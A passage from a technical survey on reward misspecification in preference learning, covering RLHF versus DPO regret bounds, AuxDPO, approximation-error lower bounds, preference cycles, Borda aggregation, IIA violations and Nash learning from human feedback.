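Training can change the total probability of a leaf but not the proportions within it. If 1% of the reference policy's answers in the last leaf have 2,000 words, the same is true of the optimised policy. When the leaf's total probability rises from 5% to 50%, 2,000-word answers rise from 0.05% to 0.5% of all answers, whether or not people would like them. Without the penalty, the policy could write only 2,000-word answers and still get the highest fitted reward.

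One misleading data point can also set the reward for a large region. In the tree for the chase task, one leaf contained a single step from a successful flight. The leaf received that flight's high score, although the aircraft was far from its target at that step. Such a mistake barely affects the average error on the data, but a policy trained to maximize reward may steer the aircraft into the region that leaf covers. Scornet and colleagues note a related limit of their theorem, which is that a forest's average error can go to zero while its predictions at particular points, especially near the edges of the data, stay wrong.

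Disagreement among the trees in a forest doesn't reliably indicate that an answer is far from the data. Each tree's prediction is constant beyond the last threshold, so the trees disagree no more about a 20,000-word answer than about a 2,000-word one. In the linear methods described earlier, the penalty for uncertainty grows as the features move further from the data. A pessimistic method that uses a forest would need a separate measure of that distance.

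## When the true reward lies outside the class

People's real preferences are unlikely to fit any practical model class exactly. When they don't, the maximum likelihood estimate still converges as data accumulate, but its limit depends on which comparisons the analyst collected.

### The best-fitting reward

With unlimited data, maximum likelihood selects the member $r$ of the class that minimises

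$$\sum_{x,y,y'} w(x,y,y')\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(x,y,y')\,\big\|\,p_r(x,y,y')\big).$$

Here $w$ is the share of comparisons that pair $y$ with $y'$ on prompt $x$, $p^*$ is the true probability that people prefer $y$, and $p_r$ is the probability that $r$ predicts. The minimiser is the best-fitting reward, which statisticians call pseudo-true. If the class contains the true reward, that reward makes the sum zero for any weights $w$, so the choice of comparisons affects only the speed of learning. Otherwise a better fit on some comparisons means a worse fit on others, and the weights determine the trade-off. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves this for DPO and connects it to Halbert White's 1982 work on misspecified models. The same calculation applies to a separate reward model.

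In the answer-length example, people pick the better response 73.1% of the time, and the length-only class has a single weight $\theta$ on long responses. If 80% of the compared prompts are factual questions and the rest are essays, long responses win $0.8\times0.269+0.2\times0.731=36.1\%$ of all comparisons. The best-fitting weight reproduces that overall rate, so $\theta$ tends to $\log(0.361/0.639)\approx-0.57$. A policy that maximises this reward always answers briefly, which is the worse response to every essay prompt. Its regret therefore stays at 0.2 no matter how much data there is.

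| Factual share of comparisons | Limit of $\theta$ | Length chosen | Regret with the same prompts in use | Regret if 20% of prompts in use are factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $-0.89$ | Short | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| 80% | $-0.57$ | Short | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 50% | $0$ | No preference | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20% | $+0.57$ | Long | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A class with the interaction term would reach zero regret in every row.

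Standard measures of uncertainty do not reveal that the true reward lies outside the class. In the 80% case, a typical 95% confidence interval for $\theta$ runs from $-0.70$ to $-0.44$ with 1,000 comparisons and from $-0.58$ to $-0.56$ with 100,000, but the correct weight for essays is $+1$. A pessimistic method would also choose short responses, because they score higher under every weight it treats as compatible with the data.

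The penalty for moving away from the reference policy limits the damage if that policy is good. Suppose the reference policy picks the right length 80% of the time for both kinds of prompt, which gives an average true reward of 0.80. Optimising against $\theta=-0.57$ with $\beta=0.5$ raises the average to 0.85, although the share of essays with the right length falls from 80% to 56%. With $\beta=0.1$, only 1% of essays have the right length and the average falls back to 0.80, even though the fitted reward continues to rise.

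Unlike in the cases so far, the best-fitting reward can lead to the worse of the two fixed lengths, because a comparison records which response a person prefers but carries little information about how much better it is. Suppose 80% of prompts are factual questions, with a reward gap of 1 as before, and the rest are essays, with a gap of 5. Long responses now win 41% of comparisons, so $\theta$ is still negative and the policy always answers briefly. This loses $0.2\times5=1$ in reward on average, while always writing at length would lose $0.8\times1=0.8$.

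Shi and colleagues derive what the reward stage should minimise instead, assuming the policy class can represent the optimal policy for every reward in the reward class. The gradient they derive is the gradient of the squared error in reward gaps, over pairs of responses drawn from the policy that the current reward induces. Maximum likelihood uses errors in choice probabilities, over the pairs in the data. Both criteria select the true reward if the reward class contains it, but they can disagree otherwise. In the example with unequal stakes, minimising the squared error in the gaps would give $\theta=0.8\times(-1)+0.2\times5=0.2$, and the policy would choose the better length.

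### An approximation term in the regret bound

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, bound the regret of RLHF and DPO when the true reward is outside the class. Their reward class is linear with $d_R$ features, and their policies are loglinear, meaning that $\pi(y\mid x)\propto\exp(\theta\cdot\psi(x,y))$ with $d_P$ features $\psi$. They assume that some reward in the class is within $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$ of the truth for every prompt and response. Leaving out constants, logarithms and coverage factors, the regret is at most the sum of three terms:

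| Source of loss | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| The penalty | $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{opt}}\Vert\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{opt}}\Vert\pi_{\text{ref}})$ |
| Finite data | $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ | $d_P/(\beta n)$ |
| True reward outside the class | $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$ | $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta^*}\Vert\pi^*)$, or $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$ if smaller |

The policy $\pi_{\text{opt}}$ maximises the true reward alone, $\pi^*$ maximises the penalised objective, and $\pi_{\theta^*}$ is the best loglinear policy for that objective. More data does not reduce the last term for RLHF. Nika and colleagues argue that DPO can do better, because setting $\beta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ makes its last term vanish if the KL divergence in that term stays bounded.

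That condition is hard to meet. By the formula for the penalised objective given at the start, the best loglinear policy falls short of the optimum by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta^*}\Vert\pi^*)$. Suppose the policies can choose a length but can't adjust it to the type of prompt, 80% of prompts are factual, and the reference policy picks each length half the time. The shortfall is then 0.076 at $\beta=1$ and 0.200 at $\beta=0.1$, and it stays near 0.2 for smaller $\beta$ because the divergence grows like $1/\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ helps only if the policy class comes close to $\pi^*$. Nika and colleagues assume that the class contains $\pi^*$, so DPO's advantage in their analysis comes from a rich policy class.

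The RLHF term, $2\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$, can also be too small. It measures the distance to the closest reward in the class, but maximum likelihood finds the one that best fits the data. Suppose the class scores responses by accuracy and politeness, each from 0 to 1, and that weights of 0.5 and 0.4 come within 0.001 of every true reward. The data compare two responses whose accuracy differs by only 0.01, and two others whose politeness differs by 1. The linear gap for the first pair is 0.005, but an error of 0.001 in each response's reward can reduce the true gap to 0.003. Maximum likelihood then gives accuracy a weight of 0.3, so the policy prefers a response that is only polite, worth 0.4, to one that is only accurate, worth 0.5. It loses about 0.1 even with unlimited data, although $2\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$ is 0.002. A valid bound has to multiply $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$ by a factor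 that depends on how well the comparisons cover each feature.

### When RLHF or DPO does better

Shi and colleagues compare the two methods with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so that only the model classes matter. They measure performance by the penalised objective under the true reward:

| | Reward class contains the truth | Reward class lacks the truth |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy class contains $\pi^*$** | Both methods find $\pi^*$ | DPO finds $\pi^*$; RLHF can do worse |
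| **Policy class lacks $\pi^*$** | RLHF finds the best policy in the class; DPO can do worse | Either can win |

A small example illustrates both unequal cases. Three responses to a single prompt have true rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The reference policy is uniform, and the third response's features lie halfway between those of the first two, so any linear reward must give the third response the average of the other two scores. It can score the third below one of the others only by scoring the first two differently, even though they are equally good. The best-fitting linear reward gives all three the same score.

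If the policy class is loglinear in these features, the reward implied by a DPO policy has the same restriction. DPO therefore stays at the uniform policy, which has an objective value of 0.67. RLHF with the true reward, optimising over the same policies at $\beta=0.1$, puts nearly all the probability on one of the good responses and reaches 0.89. If instead the reward class is linear and the policy class is unrestricted, RLHF learns the flat reward and stays at 0.67, while DPO finds the optimal policy, which has an objective value of 0.96.

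When neither class contains the true reward, RLHF and DPO give the same policy if the reward class equals the class of rewards that the policies imply. If one class is strictly larger, the method that uses it does not always do better. In a construction by Shi and colleagues, the reward class contains a single incorrect reward function, which scores the two good responses 0.1 and $-0.1$ and the bad one 0. With $\beta=0.1$, RLHF obtains an objective of 0.73, while DPO obtains 0.67 with its larger class, because the reward function's arbitrary preference between the good responses moves probability away from the bad one.

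Online DPO collects new comparisons from the current policy, which changes the weights $w$ and hence the best-fitting reward. Shi and colleagues prove that this can improve on both standard methods when the two classes match. They also construct a task with a restricted policy class where online DPO does no better than ordinary DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring its objective closer to RLHF's.

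### The GPT-2 experiment

To test this analysis, Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on prompts from a safety data set. An existing reward model, GPT2-large-harmless, served as the oracle, so its scores were the true rewards by definition. They produced the four cases as follows:

| | Rich version | Restricted version |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The oracle itself | GPT-2 Large with a linear head, training only the head and the last block of layers |
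| Policy | GPT-2 Large, training every layer | The same model with the first half of its blocks frozen |

The experiments used 10,000 prompts for training and 2,000 for evaluation, with three random seeds. For DPO, they used the online version, in which the oracle supplied exact choice probabilities for responses from the current policy.

RLHF did better than DPO when the reward was the oracle and the policy was restricted. DPO did better when the reward model was restricted, whether the policy was fully trained or also restricted. Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's advantage when both were restricted to the weak reward model. When both the reward and policy classes are rich, theory predicts that the two methods reach the same final policy, but RLHF gained an advantage as the researchers scaled the rewards up from 0.4 to 4 times their original size. Their explanation is that online DPO's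 training objective approximates the true objective less well when rewards are large.

The results fit the theory, but they don't isolate the effect of the model classes. The restricted reward model learned from a fixed set of 9,000 comparisons, whereas DPO could query the oracle about every new response. RLHF's disadvantage in that case may therefore come partly from limited data. It is also unknown whether the fully trained policy could represent $\pi^*$. Shi and colleagues cite larger studies with similar patterns, including one with Llama models in which RLHF beat DPO when the reward signal was perfect.

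### How DPO can reverse a preference

In the three-response task above, DPO merely fails to improve on the reference policy. Gopalan and colleagues show that it can also make the policy worse. Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single adjustable weight:

$$\pi_\theta=\frac{(e^{\theta},\,e^{-\theta},\,1)}{1+e^{\theta}+e^{-\theta}}.$$

The reference policy has $\theta=0$ and is uniform. Up to a constant, the implied reward $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is $(\alpha,-\alpha,0)$ with $\alpha=\beta\theta$. It can therefore place the first response above the third only by placing the second below it. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, whose true gap is 1, the best fit is $\alpha\approx1$. At $\beta=1$ the policies are:

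| Response | True reward | Reference | DPO | RLHF with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 33% | 67% | 9% |
| Second | 3 | 33% | 9% | 66% |
| Third | 1 | 33% | 24% | 25% |
| **Average reward** | | **2.00** | **1.85** | **2.42** |

In this example, DPO makes the best response the least likely and lowers the average reward, even with unlimited data, exact optimisation and a reference policy that covers every response. RLHF uses the same restricted policies, but its learned reward correctly ranks the second response highest. It can't reduce the average reward below the reference policy's, because it can always keep the reference policy. RLHF would lose this protection if its reward class were similarly restricted, since the protection depends on the learned reward being right.

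The reversal requires comparisons between the first and third responses to make up more than about 65% of the total, if the other two pairs are equally common. With equal numbers of all three pairs, $\alpha$ is about $-0.43$, and DPO correctly favours the second response.

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an auxiliary variable $\delta(x,y)$ to the implied reward of each response in the data. These variables can absorb the part of people's preferences that the policy cannot express. To stop them from also absorbing what the policy should learn, the method requires

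$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]=0.$$

Under this condition, adding $\delta$ to the reward does not change, to first order, the direction in which RLHF moves the policy. In the example, the condition requires the first two responses to have the same $\delta$. If $c$ is this shared value minus the third response's $\delta$, the fitted reward becomes $(\alpha+c,\,-\alpha+c,\,0)$. It matches all the true reward gaps at $c=1.5$ and $\alpha=-0.5$, whatever the mix of comparisons, so the policy now moves towards the best response.

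The theorem for AuxDPO requires a large $\beta$, which keeps the policy close to the reference. In the example, the weights from AuxDPO and RLHF differ by only about 5% at $\beta=10$. At $\beta=1$, AuxDPO raises the average reward to 2.20, but RLHF raises it about twice as much.

The practical version of AuxDPO has two auxiliary variables per comparison, estimates the condition from the training responses, and enforces it through a penalty. A language model usually has far more weights than there are training responses, so the gradients of the responses can be linearly independent. If they are, only $\delta=0$ satisfies the condition exactly, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. The behaviour of the practical version then depends on how loosely the penalty enforces the condition, which the theorem does not cover.

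In experiments, AuxDPO improved on DPO. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many disciplines, Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.4% correctly before preference training. After training on preferences made from the same kind of question, it scored 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. After training on UltraFeedback, a general preference data set, it scored 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. In a separate test of whether three models ranked the right response above a wrong one, AuxDPO beat DPO in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and training data. The experiments compared AuxDPO with DPO and two of its variants, but not with two-stage RLHF, and they do not show how much of the gain came from correcting misspecification.

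### Small errors in Q-functions

A reward that is slightly wrong everywhere is harmless on average over the data. If a linear class comes within $\varepsilon$ of a function everywhere, ordinary regression on $n$ examples with $d$ features has a mean squared error of order $d/n+\varepsilon^2$. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, contrast this with finding the best action. A learner that looks for the highest value may end up where the errors are largest.

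Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) prove how serious this can be for Q-functions in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* Their task is a tree like Chen and Jiang's, but with two branches at each of its $H$ levels and a reward of 1 at the end of only one path. Without further information, finding that path takes on the order of $2^H$ attempts.

The features appear to help. Each state has a feature vector of length about 1, nearly at right angles to the vectors of all other states. At every level, only one state leads to the reward. If the weights equal that state's feature vector, the linear function is close to 1 there and within $\delta$ of 0 elsewhere, so it approximates the optimal Q-function. Similar constructions approximate the Q-functions of all other policies. But the learner can't find these weights without first finding the path to the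 reward. To find a policy within 0.5 of optimal with probability 0.9, it needs a number of attempts of at least the order of

$$\min\big\{|\mathcal{S}|,\ 2^H,\ e^{d\delta^2/16}\big\},$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. This holds even if the learner knows all the transitions, and nothing in the task is random. With exactly linear Q-functions, deterministic tasks like this one are easy, so a small approximation error can make an exponential difference.

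For a fixed error, more features make the worst case harder. At $\delta=0.1$, the exponential term is about 13 with 4,096 features and 70 billion with 40,000, because a higher-dimensional space can hold many more nearly perpendicular vectors. Du, Kakade and colleagues note that random feature vectors would almost always work in their construction. Useful features for language should make the problem easier, since they give similar vectors to texts of similar quality, but an assumption about approximation error alone does not guarantee that features have this property.

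Lattimore and colleagues identify the size of error that a learner has to accept. They consider a single decision among $k$ actions, with rewards within $\varepsilon$ of a linear function. Finding an action within $\delta$ of the best can require at least

$$\frac12\exp\Big(\frac{d-1}{8}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\delta^2}\Big)$$

trials when $k$ is large enough, even though each trial reveals the action's exact reward. With 4,096 features and $\delta=5\varepsilon$, this is about 390 million.

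A learner that accepts a larger loss needs far fewer trials. About $4d\log\log d+16$ trials, or 35,000 with 4,096 features, are enough to guarantee a loss of at most about $2\varepsilon(1+\sqrt{2d})$, which here is $183\varepsilon$. The learner has to choose which actions to try by a classical method of experimental design, so that the estimate for every other action is a weighted combination of the measured rewards. The absolute values of the weights add up to at most $\sqrt{2d}$, so measurement errors of up to $\varepsilon$ contribute at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{2d}$ to any estimate. With a poor choice of actions, the factor can be much larger, as in the example of accuracy and politeness, where two responses with almost the same accuracy determined the weight on accuracy.

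The planning horizon multiplies the error further. Lattimore and colleagues assume that linear functions approximate the Q-functions of all policies to within $\varepsilon$, and that the learner can query a simulator in any state. They prove that approximate policy iteration, which repeatedly estimates a policy's Q-function and then improves the policy, finds one whose loss is at most of order

$$\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt d}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

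For 4,096 features and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is $640{,}000\,\varepsilon$, ignoring constants. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward is at most 100, so the bound is uninformative unless the Q-functions are accurate to within about 0.00016.

### Bounds for penalised learning

The penalty in RLHF reduces the effect of small reward errors. When a reward is slightly wrong, the optimal policy for it falls short of the maximum penalised objective by about $\frac{1}{2\beta}$ times the variance of the error under that policy. At $\beta=0.1$, the shortfall is about 0.05 for errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.0005 for errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. It depends on the square of the error because the objective is flat near its maximum.

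Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, build regret bounds on this property. Their learner observes a noisy reward after each action. It fits the rewards by least squares, adds a bonus for uncertainty plus the misspecification level $\zeta$, and follows the optimal penalised policy for the result. The level $\zeta$ is the largest error, over all prompts and responses, of the closest function in the class. With $\eta=1/\beta$, their theorem for single decisions bounds the total loss over $T$ rounds by a constant times

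$$\eta\Big[D\log\frac{NT}{\delta}+T\zeta^2\Big],$$

where $N$ is the number of functions in the class and $D$ measures how often new data can surprise the learner. For a linear class, $D$ is roughly the number of features. As $T$ grows, the average loss per round would fall to the order of $\eta\zeta^2$, which does not depend on the number of features.

This last term conflicts with the kind of example Lattimore and colleagues analyse. Suppose that one of $10^{26}$ actions has a reward of 1, the rest have a reward of 0, and the reference policy is uniform. With 480 million features, a class with one linear function for each action can come within $\zeta=0.002$ of the truth. At $\eta=120$, the best policy has an objective of 0.5. A learner with $10^{20}$ rounds has at most a one-in-a-million chance of trying the right action, so it loses about 0.5 per round. The term $\eta\zeta^2$ is only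 0.0005, and the other term is smaller still. Larger versions of the example widen the gap without limit.

The squared-error property is sound, but the fitted reward may not be as accurate as the closest function in the class. Misspecification can increase the squared error over past rounds by as much as $T\zeta^2$, and the bonus has to account for this. A standard way to do this is to multiply $T\zeta^2$ by $D$, which removes the conflict.

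For tasks of $H$ steps, Hong and colleagues replace Bellman completeness with an approximate version. Whenever the algorithm computes a penalised Bellman backup, the class must contain a function within $\zeta$ of it for every state and action. This is weaker than requiring the same for every function in the class, but it is still a condition on backups and not just on the true Q-function. The bound on total loss, without logarithms, is

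$$\eta H^2D_H+\eta H^3T\zeta^2,$$

with $D_H$ as the sum of the complexity measures over the steps. Even this bound, which has the same missing factor, becomes weak quickly. With $H=20$, $\eta=10$ and $\zeta=0.01$, the second term is 8 per episode, when the greatest possible total reward is 20.

The theorems assume finite classes and noise without heavy tails. The algorithms need to know $\zeta$ in advance, although Hong and colleagues outline a way to search over possible values. They leave open whether the dependence on $H$ is necessary. They also warn that the penalty may not protect against heavy-tailed errors in the reward, which overrate a few responses by a very large amount. Their learner observes rewards directly, and they leave preference feedback for future work.

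## When no single reward explains the choices

The length-only class is too small, and adding an interaction term fixes it. A different problem arises when people's choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model for any reward function. There is then no true reward for a class to contain. A larger network doesn't help, because the choice model makes a wrong assumption about how choices depend on rewards.

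### A cycle that no reward can fit

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example with one prompt and three responses. People prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, $y_2$ to $y_3$, and $y_3$ to $y_1$, each with probability 2/3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each of these preferences implies a reward difference of $\log 2$, so the three differences sum to $3\log2\approx2.08$. But for any reward function,

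$$[r(y_1)-r(y_2)]+[r(y_2)-r(y_3)]+[r(y_3)-r(y_1)]=0.$$

If people compare all three pairs equally often, the best scalar fit gives every response the same reward. The reason is that maximum likelihood matches each response's average win rate, and each response here wins 2/3 of the time against one rival and 1/3 against the other, an average of one half. The constant reward predicts even odds for every pair. Compared with the true probabilities, this costs

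$$\tfrac23\log\tfrac{2/3}{1/2}+\tfrac13\log\tfrac{1/3}{1/2}\approx0.057$$

nats (units of log-likelihood) on each comparison of two distinct responses, however much data there is.

Choices can also violate the model without forming a cycle. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the model requires them to prefer A to C 88% of the time. If they actually prefer A to C 60% of the time, no reward function fits all three percentages.

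A cycle doesn't require anyone to be inconsistent. Suppose that three equally common kinds of reader rank a short, a medium and a long answer as follows:

| Reader | Favourite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a hurry | Short | Medium | Long |
| Wants an explanation | Medium | Long | Short |
| Wants full detail or just the gist | Long | Short | Medium |

Two of the three kinds prefer short to medium, two prefer medium to long, and two prefer long to short. Pooling their choices gives the cycle above.

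### What a richer embedding changes

Most reward models compute $r(x,y)=g(\phi(x,y))$, where $g$ turns the embedding $\phi$ into a score, so responses with the same embedding get the same reward. Let $\bar p$ be the pooled probability of preferring one response to another. Let $\tilde p_\phi$ be the average of $\bar p$ over all pairs that the embedding cannot tell apart from that one. Dong and colleagues prove that a reward's excess loss over perfect knowledge of $\bar p$ splits exactly into two terms:

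$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,\tilde p_\phi)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p_\phi\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta r))\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}},$$

where $\Delta r$ is the reward difference. The embedding loss measures the information that the embedding discards. The agreement cost measures how far the remaining preferences are from those that the reward predicts. In the three-response example, with the best scalar fit, the two terms per comparison of distinct responses are:

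| Embedding | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all three responses | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Separates only $y_2$ from the others | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Separates all three | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

The richest embedding makes the cycle visible, but it doesn't make the fit worse.

The general result needs nested embeddings, which means that a larger embedding keeps every distinction that a smaller one makes. Let $e_d$ be the mean squared difference between $\bar p$ and $\tilde p_\phi$ for an embedding of dimension $d$. Under nesting, $e_d$ cannot rise with $d$, and neither can the embedding loss. For the agreement cost, Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound proportional to

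$$\bar P^{2\delta}-\frac{3\,e_d}{\delta^2},\qquad 0<\delta<\tfrac14.$$

Here $\bar P^{2\delta}$ is a weighted share of triples in which each response beats the next with probability at least $\frac12+2\delta$. The bound rises as $e_d$ falls, but it is loose. In the three-response example, it stays below zero until the typical error in $\tilde p_\phi$ falls to about 0.01. It also covers only rewards whose predictions are no more one-sided than $\tilde p_\phi$, which can exclude the best fit. In the example with 73%, 73% and 60%, the best-fitting reward predicts 72% for the last pair instead of 60%.

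Dong and colleagues measured both terms on simulated preferences and on three real data sets: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of sushi types) and MT-Bench (human judgments of chatbot dialogues). They converted the ratings and rankings into pairwise preferences and embedded the texts with pre-trained sentence encoders. As the dimension grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose on every data set. The total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension.

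The theory does not explain those intermediate minima. With nested embeddings, the larger embedding can represent every reward the smaller one can, so the lowest achievable total can't rise as the embedding grows. One possible cause is that gradient descent stopped short of the best fit. In the DPO runs, the researchers averaged a fixed policy's implied rewards over responses with the same embedding instead of refitting the policy for each dimension. The experiments show that finer embeddings expose more disagreement, but they don't show that coarser embeddings give better rewards. As with linear heads, a small embedding can still be the better choice when data are scarce.

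### Pooled annotators and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity. They prove that, if annotators compare all pairs equally often and the reward class is unrestricted, the fitted reward ranks responses by their average probability of being preferred to the others, which is called the Borda count after a voting rule.

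The Borda count doesn't account for how strongly people hold their preferences. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly high-income students, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users lose 0.1 from an answer that mentions the grant, and 20% gain 5. Mentioning it raises the average benefit by 0.92 but loses 80% of comparisons. A reward gap of $\log4\approx1.39$ in favour of leaving it out reproduces these choices exactly, so the class contains a reward that fits perfectly but doesn't measure average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

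The ranking can also depend on which other responses are in the data. Suppose A beats B 51% of the time and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. A beats each of the others more than half the time, but its average win rate is 53% and B's is 72%, so the fitted reward is higher for B. Without C in the data, it would be higher for A.

Siththaranjan and colleagues address this by estimating a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. They tested the method on a data set in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no label showing which. On jailbreak prompts, which are designed to elicit harmful answers, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response to the safe one 25% of the time. Scoring each response by the bottom percentile of its estimated distribution reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only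 from 68% to 66%. This is pessimism about disagreement between annotators, whereas the pessimism in earlier sections concerned limited data.

### Near-duplicates among the options

When people choose from more than two responses, the usual model makes each response's probability proportional to $e^{r}$. This implies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the ratio between two responses' probabilities doesn't depend on the other options. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, show that near-duplicates break this assumption. Suppose 60% of people prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, and they choose among two equivalent short answers and one long one. Each short answer gets 30% of the choices and the long one gets 40%, so the model gives the long answer a reward higher by $\log(4/3)\approx0.29$ than either short one. With comparisons between one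 short and one long answer, the model would have correctly given the short one the higher reward, by $\log(3/2)\approx0.41$.

Xu and colleagues confirmed the effect with a language model as the reward model. They used a single question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, with concise answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. Simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, regardless of how many answers each model supplied. When each query had one GPT-3.5 answer and one GPT-4 answer, the trained reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. When each training query had one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, its accuracy on test pairs dropped below 50%. The three GPT-4 answers had split their 70%, so annotators chose each one about 23% of the time, less often than the GPT-3.5 answer, which they chose 30% of the time.

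Xu and colleagues suggest converting such choices into several pairwise ones, but warn that this may have other flaws. The simplest conversion, which counts the chosen answer as beating each of the others, doesn't help here. A GPT-3.5 answer wins 30% of queries and beats three GPT-4 answers each time, so GPT-3.5 averages 0.9 victories over GPT-4 per query. GPT-4 averages only 0.7 victories over GPT-3.5. This problem is much smaller with ordinary pairwise data.

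The dynamic discrete choice model also assumes IIA, because the person's random shocks are independent across actions. In the earlier example of support requests, the operator asked for details 70% of the time, which gave asking a Q-value of 0.85. If the log had recorded two interchangeable wordings of the question as separate actions, each chosen 35% of the time, both would have had a Q-value of only 0.15.

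### Wrong assumptions about foresight and noise

An analyst can seldom tell from records of actions that the choice model is wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies Boltzmann-rational behaviour, in which action probabilities are proportional to exponentials of scaled Q-values. Any behaviour that gives every action a positive probability is Boltzmann-rational for some reward function. With a rich enough class of reward functions, an analyst who assumes the wrong discount factor or noise distribution can therefore fit the data perfectly and still recover the wrong reward.

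Suppose that the person's discount factor is $\gamma$, the analyst assumes $\gamma'$, and the Q-values are otherwise correct. The recovered reward is

$$\hat r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma'\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]=r(s,a)+(\gamma-\gamma')\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

If the analyst assumes too little foresight, they count part of the future value as immediate reward, and a planner that looks ahead then counts it again. Suppose guessing at an answer earns 0.6, while asking what the user meant earns nothing immediately and 0.5 after the reply. For a fully far-sighted person, asking has a Q-value of 0.5. An analyst who assumes $\gamma'=0$ treats this 0.5 as the immediate reward for asking. A planner then adds the 0.5 that follows the reply, giving asking a value of 1.0, so it asks and earns 0.1 less than it would by guessing.

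A small error in the discount factor can cause a large error in the recovered reward, because values accumulate over many steps. With rewards of up to 1 per step and $\gamma=0.99$, a state can have a value of 100. If the learner assumes $\gamma'=0.98$, a recovered reward can be off by 1, as much as the largest true reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves that the standard models of behaviour are not robust to any misspecification of the discount factor.

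Assuming the wrong size for the noise is less of a problem. Doubling both the rewards and the shocks leaves behaviour unchanged, so an analyst who makes this mistake recovers the rewards multiplied by a positive constant, which still ranks policies correctly. The paper confirms that the Boltzmann-rational model is robust to any error of this kind. However, the scale of the rewards still matters in the penalised objective.

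The shape of the noise matters more. Suppose the support operator asks for details in 99.9% of cases and then answers in 99.99%, and that $\gamma=0.8$. With Gumbel shocks, asking has a Q-value of 6.9 and the next state is worth 9.2, so the reward for asking is $6.9-0.8\times9.2\approx-0.46$. With Gaussian shocks of the same variance, the two values are 5.6 and 6.7, and the reward is about $+0.21$. Both models fit the choices perfectly, so even a larger sample would not show whether asking is good in itself.

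*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares these models with one that assumes perfectly optimal choices. The optimal-choice model is not robust to any misspecification, while the Boltzmann-rational model is robust to many kinds. Allowing for noise therefore helps, even if the assumed form of the noise is slightly wrong.

### Modelling preferences directly

One way to avoid the Bradley–Terry assumption is to learn a preference function $P(y\succ y'\mid x)$, which takes both responses as input and predicts which one people prefer. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, combine this with a new goal. Their policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies each write a response and try to have theirs preferred:

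$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\min_{\pi'}\ P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

No other policy beats $\pi^*$ more than half the time. In the three-response cycle, it chooses each response with probability 1/3.

The Nash policy also changes smoothly as the population changes. Suppose 34% of readers are in a hurry and the other two kinds make up 33% each. The Nash policy then writes short, medium and long answers 34%, 32% and 34% of the time. The short answer has the highest Borda count, so a policy that maximises the fitted reward always writes it. If readers who want an explanation become the 34%, that policy switches entirely to medium answers.

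This approach moves realizability to a class of preference functions. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, assume a finite class $\mathcal{P}$ "large enough so that" it contains the true preference function. For a pessimistic method, they bound how much worse the learned policy does against its strongest opponent than the equilibrium does:

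$$\text{gap}\ \le\ 4\sqrt{\frac{2\,C\,\log(|\mathcal{P}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

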